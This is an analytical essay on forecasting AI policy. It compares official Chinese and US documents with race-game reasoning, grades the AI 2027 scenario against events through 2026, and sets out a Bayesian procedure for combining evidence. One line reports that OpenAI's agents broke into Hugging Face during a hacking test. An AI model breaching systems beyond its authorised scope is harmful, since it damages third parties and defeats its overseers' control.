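The Commission's report runs to 793 pages and has 344 endnotes, but its few mentions of AGI are all in the passages that recommend an American race. The report contains no substantial evidence that China was racing. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* also cites an analysis by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who looked for such evidence and found none. Critics noticed technical mistakes, including references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3". The Commission also defined AGI in one sentence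 as both matching human abilities and surpassing the sharpest human minds. These mistakes are embarrassing for a body proposing a wartime effort, but they are not evidence of what China is doing.

The best defence of the Commission is that a government might race in secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that China is racing for AGI. If public evidence would be missing 60% of the time during a race and 95% of the time otherwise, its absence lowers the forecast only to about 21%. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't prove that China wasn't racing, but the Commission needed positive evidence to justify the enormous programme it was asking for.

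The American crash programme it recommended in response to China would also give Beijing a much better reason to start its own, as the race games with distrustful players predict.

### How *AI 2027* arrived at its China

*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. He and his colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, each continuing from the last, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, according to an account of the writing that BMann Consulting's *AI 2027* reproduces.

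The method is a kind of actor model that uses the authors' judgement instead of payoffs. In the scenario, China starts 2026 short of computing power, and its leader favours manufacturing and distrusts software companies. By mid-year China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind the leading American one. Hawks in the Party persuade the leader that he can't ignore the race any longer, and he commits fully. This is more realistic than modelling China as a single player with a fixed preference for winning, because a real leader can change his mind when his advisers disagree.

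The consequences are specific enough to check:

- By mid-2026 the government has begun to nationalise AI research, and companies have started sharing ideas.
- A secure development zone exists at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and receives over 80% of new chips.
- By the end of 2026 the companies are sharing the trained models themselves and dividing work between their data centres, and the zone's share of new chips is above 90%.
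- By mid-2027 the best researchers have all joined a single collective led by DeepCent.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. No comparable trend suggested that the Chinese government would change its mind. The team's published biographies mention forecasting, AI governance, safety research and chips, but no expertise on China. Some of their many reviewers did know the country, including Helen Toner, who has translated Chinese writing about AI.

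The tabletop exercise described in AI Futures Project's *About Us* can't fill this gap. It begins in April 2027, when China has already stolen an American model and is close behind. The race is already under way, so players' choices can't show whether China would have started one. *About Us* also says that major government intervention is unlikely before anyone builds an automated research engineer. In the scenario, however, China begins to nationalise AI research about half a year before an AI reaches roughly that level. The two are hard to reconcile unless the statement was only about the US government, which it may have been.

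Critics have also questioned why the governments race so single-mindedly. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review that accepts much of the technical forecast, argues that the arms race depends on two assumptions: that small leads in AI quickly become huge ones, and that a huge lead gives one country a decisive advantage over all the others. The reviewer doubts both, and thinks that real leaders would be frightened by the prospect of upsetting nuclear deterrence, whereas the American officials in the scenario are "jubilant". This is a good objection to the later part of the scenario, but it matters less for mid-2026, because believing that AI might be decisive could be enough to make Beijing act.

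The forecast's due date isn't entirely clear. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's co-authors, has China waking up around early 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything slipped in proportion, the events predicted for mid-2026 would happen around March 2027. A forecaster can reasonably issue a new forecast with the new date, but the original must still be graded against its own date.

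### What had happened by December 2026

The race view in this table comes from *AI 2027*, except in the second row, where it comes from the Commission.

| Decision | What the texts implied | What the race view implied | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State backing for AI, August 2025 to March 2026 | Broad support aimed at adoption | Little support until mid-2026, then full commitment | AI Plus in August 2025 and a much larger place for AI in the March 2026 plan | Texts |
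| AGI as a national goal, March 2026 | One research direction among many | Already the object of a race in 2024 | One cautious phrase in the Five-Year Plan and none in the work report | Texts, for public policy only |
| Consolidation of laboratories, mid-2026 to December 2026 | Private firms compete under state guidance | Firms share ideas, then trained models, under a state-backed collective | Firms were competing and selling shares separately in March, and no takeover had happened when The Cairo Review assessed the question after June | Leans towards the texts, but unsettled |
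| Foreign chips, from November 2025 | Domestic chips replace them, even at some cost | China obtains all the chips it can, legally or by smuggling | Officials told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips | Texts |
| Rules on human-like AI services, July 2026 | Rules for particular risks as they appear | No clear prediction | Rules took effect on 15 July | Texts, weakly |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on shared risks | China seeks an arms treaty in 2027 and is rebuffed | Agreement on talks and an incident channel, with an exchange due by November | No clear winner |

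The first row fits *AI 2027* poorly because the scenario has Beijing taking AI seriously later than it did. A blogger on Tencent News noticed this within days of publication, joking beside the line about China waking up in mid-2026 that the country had surely woken up ahead of schedule. But the scenario describes China waking up to AGI, while AI Plus is mostly about using AI in factories and offices.

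The evidence on consolidation is incomplete. Sun wrote in March that the state was "not directing firms to build specific models or adopt particular chips". The developers Zhipu and MiniMax had recently listed on the stock market, and Triolo expected Moonshot to follow. It would be hard for a listed company to hide from investors for long that it was giving its best models to competitors, although separate listings don't prove that companies keep their research to themselves. The government also promised in March to support open-source AI, which is difficult to combine with a secret national collective. This evidence doesn't show what firms were doing in the second half of the year.

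The two methods differ most clearly on chips. In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. That instruction follows directly from the demand for self-reliance in Xi's remarks. Kokotajlo and colleagues had instead assumed in their scenario that China would legally import about a million older or weaker chips in the year to mid-2026, besides smuggling better ones. A government desperate for computing power would surely welcome those imports. A modeller could reply that a government planning for a long race would accept fewer chips now to have its own industry later. That is plausible, but it requires a long race, which contradicts the scenario's timing.

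The rules on human-like services apply to products such as companion chatbots. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect. Xi had asked for risk controls, and the Five-Year Plan describes regulation of this type, but a reader of either text could not have predicted which product would be regulated or in which month. A government racing to develop AI could have issued the same rules, since restricting companion chatbots does little to slow research on more powerful models.

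The texts predicted China's policy better than the race models did, but the comparison favours them. A prediction implied by a text, such as "broad support aimed at adoption", is much harder to get wrong than a forecast of 80% of new chips going to one power plant. Some of the texts also announced the policies that appear in the "what happened" column. More worryingly, a forecaster who had read nothing would have done nearly as well as the reader, except perhaps on chips and on how quickly AI moved up the government's agenda. That forecaster needed only to predict in 2024 that China would carry on as before, with private labs competing, the state subsidising them and regulators issuing narrow rules.

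The scenario also deserves some allowance for its form because, like the forecast about sabotage, it comes true only if every step does. It was presented as highly uncertain, so one missed date doesn't show a misunderstanding of China. But it does count against anyone who planned around the story as the most likely course of events.

### What the two governments agreed to discuss

The September 2026 agreement between the US and China provides for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and, separately, a channel for reporting serious incidents. The first exchange was due by November, according to the White House announcement reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's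 *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. On 10 November he said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on the sidelines of a summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remarks about the meeting were a forecast, so they shouldn't count as evidence that the governments exchanged anything.

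So far the agreement has required very little of either side, and it would suit both a government that wanted to cooperate and one that wanted to learn what its rival could do. Triolo describes some more demanding steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing those reports, and probably assign technical staff. If Beijing ordered its companies to report incidents for this purpose, that would be much better evidence of its intentions than another statement about AI benefiting humanity. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can produce.

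The dialogue is weak evidence for choosing between the two methods. Chinese officials have long said they want international cooperation on AI, preferably with a central role for the United Nations, so someone reading their statements would have expected them to accept talks. But a race game in which both players fear a disaster also predicts some interest in talking. In *AI 2027*, China is losing the race and wants an arms-control treaty, which American diplomats reject, but a treaty would require far more of both sides than a channel for incident reports.

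### What secrecy leaves unknown

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say what it has privately decided about AGI. The public account of a Politburo session is a summary that officials chose to release, and it omits any arguments among the members.

Public budgets leave large gaps too. One of China's 16 national "mega-projects" through 2030 is about AI. Outside estimates put each project at around 50 billion yuan, but according to the *China x AI Reference list*, no official figures are known. Some mega-projects are loose collections of small grants, while others are run like companies. A forecaster can't tell from this whether the state is paying for a serious attempt at AGI.

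It is also unclear how much the labs must already share with the state. Under Chinese rules on software flaws, a company whose AI finds a way to break into other systems might have to tell the government. Ding thinks this argument has some merit, but he cites a study that found the rules vague about which companies they cover and how serious a flaw must be. So the state might gain access to dangerous capabilities without owning a lab or announcing a new policy.

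A small programme is easier to keep secret than a large one. In the scenario, the collective controls nearly half of China's AI computing power. If that had happened, ordinary services would have had less computing power, and customers, investors and chip suppliers would probably have noticed. Satellites could photograph construction at Tianwan. If somebody had looked for these signs and found none, that would be strong evidence against consolidation on that scale, but only weak evidence against a few hundred researchers working on AGI in a military institute.

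*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* proposes censors' treatment of foreign forecasts as another sign to watch. In April 2025 people in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, although it describes a coup against the Party. An article on two mainstream news sites summarised the scenario's timeline but left out everything about China. If the leadership came to see AGI as a matter of national security, censors might block such forecasts more consistently and the media might settle on one official line. The sign is hard to interpret at present, because few people in China had read about the scenario and the article's writer may have censored himself. A record of how censors had treated other foreign predictions about China, including ones unrelated to AI, would make the sign more useful.

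## Did documents or race models better predict US AI policy?

American officials argue about policy in public, whereas China's leaders settle their arguments in private and publish the result. A judge, a state legislature or the next election can also undo what American officials decide. A forecaster therefore has far more to read about US policy than about Chinese policy, but can rely less on any single US document.

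The dispute over state AI laws is typical. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against freezing these laws for ten years, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. That December, Trump acted without Congress, issuing an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

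Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House then published a framework for a national standard in March 2026. In May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and the AI company xAI, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC says the replacement drops many safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws.

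By the end of November, however, the administration still had no statute. Democrats will control the House from January, and the leading bill is moving away from what Trump wanted. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-sponsor, has proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the bill. Someone who read Trump's orders could have predicted the attack on state laws, but would have been wrong to expect a national standard within a year.

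Trump's remarks are harder to use. In mid-September, Axios reported, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. On 9 November he said he didn't mind guardrails. Ten days later, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of strict regulation", though he also called for care, Excélsior reported. These remarks don't quite contradict one another, since a president can accept mild rules and reject strict ones. The audience may explain some of the difference. On 9 November his party had just lost the House, and he would need Democratic votes for any AI law. In Shenzhen he was about to meet Xi, who wants a world organisation for AI governance. A forecaster who revised a prediction after each remark would have changed it twice in ten days, though policy hadn't changed.

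### What the AI Action Plan promised

The administration's most detailed statement on AI is the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which contains more than 90 measures for speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and strengthening diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders the same day. One was meant to speed up permits for data centres and another to promote exports of American AI systems. In the third, he told federal agencies not to buy language models that officials consider ideologically biased.

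Agencies carried out several of the measures that gave them a specific job:

- The White House budget office had 120 days to write the rules on biased models. It issued them on 11 December, three weeks late.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to set up the export programme. It announced the programme on time, in October, but began by asking for comments, although the order had called for proposals from companies.
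- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, was supposed to evaluate Chinese models. It published an assessment of DeepSeek's models within ten weeks.
- The FTC was supposed to look for past orders that burdened AI developers. In December it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool.

These examples don't give a success rate, because many of the other measures are recommendations with no date. But the plan also contained early versions of two larger decisions. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and Trump's December order applied this to broadband funds. It also recommended that the government work with developers to test the most capable models for security risks, and the executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary channel for such testing. A careful reader of the plan could have expected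 something like both orders, though not their dates.

### Selling chips to China

The plan was a poor guide to chip exports. In it, officials described denying advanced AI chips to adversaries as a matter of national security and called for stricter enforcement, including ways to check where exported chips end up. Race games lead to the same forecast, because a state that wants to stay ahead has little reason to sell its rival the hardware needed to catch up.

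The administration was already doing the opposite. About a week before the plan came out, Nvidia said the government would again license sales to China of its H20 chip, which officials had restricted in April. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026, the Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials would consider these licences case by case.

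A race model can explain the sale of older chips to Chinese companies if the modeller assumes that Washington wanted those companies to depend on American technology. Some officials argued for the sale on these grounds at the time. But the model predicts the sale only if the modeller chose that goal beforehand.

The best clue was the August deal, which showed that Trump would trade access to chips for money. Forecasters could reasonably have expected a larger deal to follow if they had given this one more weight than the plan. They would still have been relying on reading, but about what the government had done with earlier licences. A bargaining model might also have helped, because it could include Nvidia, which stood to gain a great deal from the sales.

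Trump's approval of H200 sales to China did not guarantee that China would buy the chips, because Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use domestic ones a month earlier. The decision is therefore better evidence of what Washington would allow than of how much computing power China gained.

### What *AI 2027* expected from Washington

In *AI 2027*, the US government grows steadily closer to the country's leading AI company. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, says in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that he and his colleagues tried to write what they thought most likely for the broad course of government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. It is therefore fair to judge them on the broad course and to be lenient about the details.

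Lifland describes that course in the same interview. The company deliberately involves officials because it wants their help with security and would be in trouble if they later found it had hidden a powerful system. In early 2027 China steals the company's best model, which makes the race closer. Officials become more involved as AI improves, and eventually a committee of government and company representatives votes on whether to slow down.

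Astral Codex Ten predicts that the US government will start taking AI seriously in early 2027, so it's too soon to judge the forecast. AI Futures Project's grading of its own predictions doesn't settle the question either, because its finding of 65% of the predicted pace covers measurable AI progress, not politics. If politics ran behind schedule at the same rate, the government would start taking AI seriously in about February 2028.

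In some ways the US government acted at least half a year earlier than the scenario projected. By mid-2026 officials had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model and imposed export controls on the company. This supports the idea that the state would take more control of the labs as AI improved. But it counts against the scenario's explanation, which is that officials act because AI has become extremely powerful. Officials intervened even though AI had been improving more slowly than projected, at least up to early 2026. Export controls on a leading American developer are also an odd choice for a government trying to win an AI race.

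Lifland points out that a writer who forecasts by picking the most likely event for each month can miss events that are likely over three years. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening each month, the writer will never include it, although the chance that it happens at least once in 36 months is about 67%. A forecaster who reads official texts can make the same mistake, because a plan describes what officials expect to do if nothing drastic happens. Repeated assurances that the government won't take over a lab this month are compatible with a sizeable chance that it will do so within three years.

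### Would hacking bring the government in first?

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, made a more specific prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, though he stressed that his co-authors did not necessarily share his view. He expected people to become frightened of AI's use in hacking before its use in bioterrorism, because AI was improving especially fast at coding, hackers don't need laboratory supplies, and hackers outnumber would-be terrorists. He thought the government would come under intense pressure to step in once AI mastered cyberwarfare. He expected the AI companies to avoid full nationalisation but to end up in the same category as uranium mining companies, which are privately owned but matter to national security.

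The order of events fits his prediction well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. When officials met the AI companies on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce controls meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Both sides also said that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters lists no commitments on biological weapons.

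The Action Plan covered both cybersecurity and biosecurity without indicating which would become urgent first, so Alexander's prediction was more useful on this point. But his reasons concern the technology and the number of people who might misuse it, not a race between governments, so someone who rejected the race model could have made the same prediction.

He was less accurate about what the pressure would lead to. The export controls on Anthropic resemble how governments treat uranium, but for the rest of the industry, the main result so far has been a voluntary agreement.

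### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. By AGI he meant a system that could make a decade of human progress on AI algorithms in less than a year. He wrote that leaving superintelligence to a start-up would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb, and he based his forecast on what the government would want once it understood the stakes.

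In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. A generous judge might count this as "some form" of government project, though its stated purpose isn't to build AGI. Under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's strict definition of control, no publicly known project had qualified by December 2026. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has up to two years to come true.

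### Vance on a pause

In May 2025 the journalist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to AI that China controlled.

Someone who reads official statements would conclude from Vance's answer that the administration probably wouldn't pause on its own. A modeller would reach the same conclusion from a race game in which each side expects the other to continue. The two forecasts agree because Vance was reasoning like a player in that game, so a forecaster who treated them as independent evidence would count his answer twice.

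His answer is more useful than a flat refusal because it gives a reason. If he meant it, good evidence that China was pausing too could change his mind. He may have had little to gain from hiding his view, since admitting uncertainty made him look neither tough nor cautious.

Vance had also read *AI 2027*, according to remarks he made to Douthat that are quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*. The post argues that many people have taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China, whatever its authors intended. If so, a forecast of a race could make officials more inclined to race. A forecaster then can't treat an official's talk of a race as independent confirmation of the model, because the official may have got the idea from the modellers.

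### What divided the workshop in 2025

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gave a more careful estimate than either Aschenbrenner or *AI 2027*. Its workshop participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%, assuming that the first research-accelerating system arrives in the United States by 2035. They considered a consortium of labs the most likely form, at 14%, followed by a contract with a single company, at 9%. Companies might join either of these arrangements willingly, and together they made up about two-thirds of the 34%. Participants gave only 4% to a government laboratory building the system from start to finish.

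Anderson-Samways and Delaney grouped participants' reasons by theme, without saying which came from forecasters and which from specialists, so we can't tell exactly what caused the gap between the forecasters' 28% and the specialists' 40%. Besides competition with China, the reasons concerned:

- *Time.* Four thought that the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project.
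- *Attention.* One doubted that officials would notice a tenfold acceleration in research, and expected them to respond to more striking abilities later on.

- *Money.* One thought that the government would be unwilling to spend enough to compete with the leading companies. Anderson-Samways and Delaney add that a serious security shock could reverse this.

The specialists may have given higher estimates than the forecasters because they found a government-led project easier to imagine. Between them they had worked for the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory, an intelligence research agency and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. This explanation is a guess. Greater reliance on base rates would probably have raised the forecasters' estimates, so it doesn't seem to explain why theirs were lower. A tool that gave equal weight to all five classes of past technology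 put the chance of a government-led project at 59%, and eight of the 11 participants said the data had led them to raise their estimates. The gap is also small for such a small group, and would have disappeared if two of the five specialists had each answered 30 points lower.

Individual participants were also very uncertain, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The intervals of the two participants with the lowest final estimates widened during the discussion, from 2–16% to 0–35% and from 0–25% to 1–40%. The discussion therefore seems to have made the strongest sceptics less certain, though it barely changed the group's estimates. Around the same time, Metaculus users gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop transformative AI, although that question used a different definition.

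Nobody can score the 34% forecast until the system exists, but some of the reasoning behind it is easier to check. Three participants expected the government to acquire a system after a company had built it. Developers can voluntarily give federal agencies access to models before release, which is a small step in that direction but far short of handing over a model.

### The accord of September 2026

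On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

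The accord is little help in judging which method is better, because its outline was easy to predict. Anyone who had read the Action Plan and the June order would have expected a voluntary arrangement. So would a modeller who assumed that the US government wanted to beat China, or someone who knew only that President Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023.

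What happens next will be more informative. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. At the December meeting, the companies instead agreed on dates for carrying it out. According to White House wording quoted by Reuters, they "committed" to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 but will only "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then. If that difference is deliberate, the committee meetings are the most likely to miss the deadline.

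In *AI 2027*, government officials sit on the committee that makes the critical decision. Under the accord, the committee belongs to the company's board. Putting officials on these committees would be a much clearer sign than another White House ceremony that the scenario was coming true.

### A new name and a new task force

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

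The renaming makes automated reading of federal documents harder. A program that counted mentions of "superintelligence" would register a large change in September 2026, even though the government had only renamed the subject. Analysts now need other evidence of whether an American official expects AI to surpass humans, because the official may have to use the word either way.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

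Trump had signalled this a few days earlier, when he said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord. The choice of an intelligence chief fits the modellers' view that Washington will increasingly treat AI as a security problem. But Trump also told the group to consult consumers and religious organisations, which suggests its job is partly public relations. He didn't announce any power to stop a training run or acquire a model, so the arrangement doesn't meet the strict definition of control.

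A month later, the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department also has a separate task force, which Trump created in December 2025 to challenge state laws. It is therefore fighting rules on AI companies as well as people who misuse their products, so a single label such as "deregulator" or "racing power" describes only part of its policy.

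### The FTC investigation

Both methods would probably have missed the FTC's investigation of the AI industry. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the accord. Axios reported that it had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

In the Action Plan, officials had asked the FTC to make sure that earlier investigations did not unduly burden AI developers, and in July 2026 the commission had sided with the industry against the states. Someone relying on official sources would therefore have expected the FTC to leave the labs alone. So would someone modelling the government as a competitor in a race, who would have thought it had little reason to investigate its own best companies.

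The commission's record was a better guide. In September 2025 it had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children. Anyone following the FTC would have known that it could support lighter regulation and still investigate the industry. Ferguson now has to consult AI companies as a member of the Super Intelligence Force while his commission investigates them, so his next decision may be hard to predict from either role.

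### Eight decisions compared

In five of the eight rows below, the two methods give much the same forecast, which is right three times and wrong twice, so those five can't show which method is better. The expectations are reconstructions, except for the race view in the last row.

| Date | Decision | What official texts implied | What race reasoning implied | Closer to the outcome by December 2026 |
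|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Federal pressure on states with strict rules | Fewer restraints on developers | Both |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 chip sales to China | Tighter controls | Tighter controls | Neither; the August 2025 chip deal was a better guide |
| June 2026 | Order setting up voluntary access to new models | Testing in partnership with developers | No rules that would slow developers | Both |
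| By June 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic | Lighter burdens on American developers | Growing state control, but nothing that would hold back a leading lab | Race reasoning, weakly |
| 29 September 2026 | Voluntary accord with six companies | Cooperation instead of regulation | Cooperation instead of regulation | Both |
| 30 September 2026 | FTC confirms its investigation | Restraint towards AI developers | Restraint towards AI developers | Neither; the FTC's own record was a better guide |
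| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Someone to oversee the accord | Security officials take charge of the labs | Texts on its role, race reasoning on who leads it |
| 2027 or 2028 | Government AGI project | None planned | Some form of project | Not yet due; no project met the strict definition |

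## How can a forecaster combine the two methods?

When reading and modelling lead to the same wrong forecast, as they did for two of the American decisions just compared, a forecaster who uses both becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Combining the methods helps only when each brings in something the other missed, so this procedure keeps them apart until the fifth step:

1. *Fix a question that can be resolved.* Name the government, the action, the deadline and the source that will settle the answer.
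2. *Find a base rate.* Count how often similar governments took similar action in a period of the same length.
3. *List the actors and what each could gain.* Include anyone who could block the decision. Write the list before reading the latest texts, so that it doesn't just repeat them.
4. *Read the most authoritative recent texts*, and check what followed earlier ones like them.
5. *Adjust the base rate* for each piece of evidence, but only by what it adds to the others.
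6. *Record a probability* with the date and the reasons.
7. *Score it* once the outcome is known.

Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in a recent RAND tournament, starts in much the same way. He takes a base rate from historical data and then builds quantitative models, according to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*.

The first step needs more care than it seems to. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* is a good model. This question about 2025, from a public forecasting programme that has since closed, counted a law only if it mentioned AI explicitly and created binding requirements. Executive orders, research funding and definitions did not count. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) asked about controls on frontier AI development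 by July 2026, and excluded any that applied to a single company. The controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June would therefore apparently not count, even though someone who had loosely predicted "export controls on AI" would surely have claimed success.

### Will a government require licences within a year?

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate whether a government will, within a year, require companies to hold a licence before they release frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. All the numbers here are invented. The forecaster's records cover a combined 200 years in which similar governments were considering a licence for some new technology. In 20 of those years, the government introduced the licence, so the base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

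This government has published a plan that names a licensing agency and sets a deadline. Governments had published a plan this specific in 12 of the 20 years on record that brought a licence (60%) and in 27 of the 180 that didn't (15%), so the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 15, or 4. Multiplying the starting odds of 20 to 180 by 4 gives 80 to 180, which is a probability of 31%. A direct count gives the same figure, since 12 of the 39 years with such a plan brought a licence.

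The forecaster also has an incentive model, in which the government gains more from a licence than it loses. Suppose the model gives this result twice as often when a licence is coming as when it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds become:

1/9 × 4 × 2 = 8/9

That is a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The last multiplication is valid only if the model adds information that the plan doesn't already contain. Suppose the modeller inferred from the plan that the government strongly wanted to control AI. The model would then have predicted a licence after any plan of this kind, whether or not the government went on to introduce one. Its prediction would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 among governments with such plans, and the forecast should stay at 31%.

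Most real cases fall in between. A modeller might take the government's goals from the plan but estimate the strength of the opposition from a count of votes in parliament. If that justified a ratio of 1.4, the forecast would be 38%. The forecaster can get closer to the full adjustment when more of the model's inputs come from sources the government didn't write. The base rate can also overlap with the plan. If the record had included only governments with detailed plans, the 10% would already account for the plan.

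If no licence follows, the Brier scores, calculated from the unrounded forecasts, are 0.22 for the 47% forecast and 0.09 for the 31% forecast. If a licence does follow, they are 0.28 and 0.48, so the forecaster who counted the evidence twice and arrived at 47% gets the better score. One outcome is therefore not enough to show the mistake. If 31% is the right probability, double counting raises the average score only from about 0.21 to 0.24, so a forecaster would need many similar questions to notice it.

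Some forecasters average the two methods' probabilities instead of multiplying the ratios. Starting from 10%, the reader alone would give 31% and the modeller alone 18%, which average to 24%. That is too low in this example whether or not the evidence overlaps. Averaging can still work well in practice because nobody knows the true ratios and people's errors partly cancel out. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research, describes two studies in which experts adjusted statistical predictions. Combining the statistical and adjusted predictions was more accurate than using either alone, and equal weights worked best on average.

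### What forecasting tournaments show

Tetlock's study of political experts is the usual source for the claim that people who draw on several kinds of evidence forecast better. He followed 284 experts for about 20 years and had collected more than 82,000 predictions by 2003, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock scored them on calibration (whether events they called 70% likely happened 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether they gave higher probabilities to the things that happened).

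The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance. They also overestimated the probability of change, more than well-read amateurs did, according to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book. This is a good reason to start from a base rate.

Tetlock also found that experts who combine many smaller ideas, whom he called foxes, were less overconfident than hedgehogs, who explain as much as they can with one theory. A forecaster who applies one race game to every decision in Washington and Beijing is a hedgehog, and so is one who trusts every official plan.

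The US intelligence tournament gives more precise effect sizes. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events between 2011 and 2013. An intelligence research agency chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned some people to teams and some to training in probability. They scored forecasts on a Brier scale from 0 (best) to 2, which gives yes-or-no questions double the score of the 0-to-1 version. Participants averaged 0.30, while giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.53.

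| What the researchers measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts per question (how often people updated) | 0.49 |
| Working in a team (random assignment) | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question | 0.30 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probability (random assignment) | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Calling oneself a fox | 0.09, not significant by the researchers' account |

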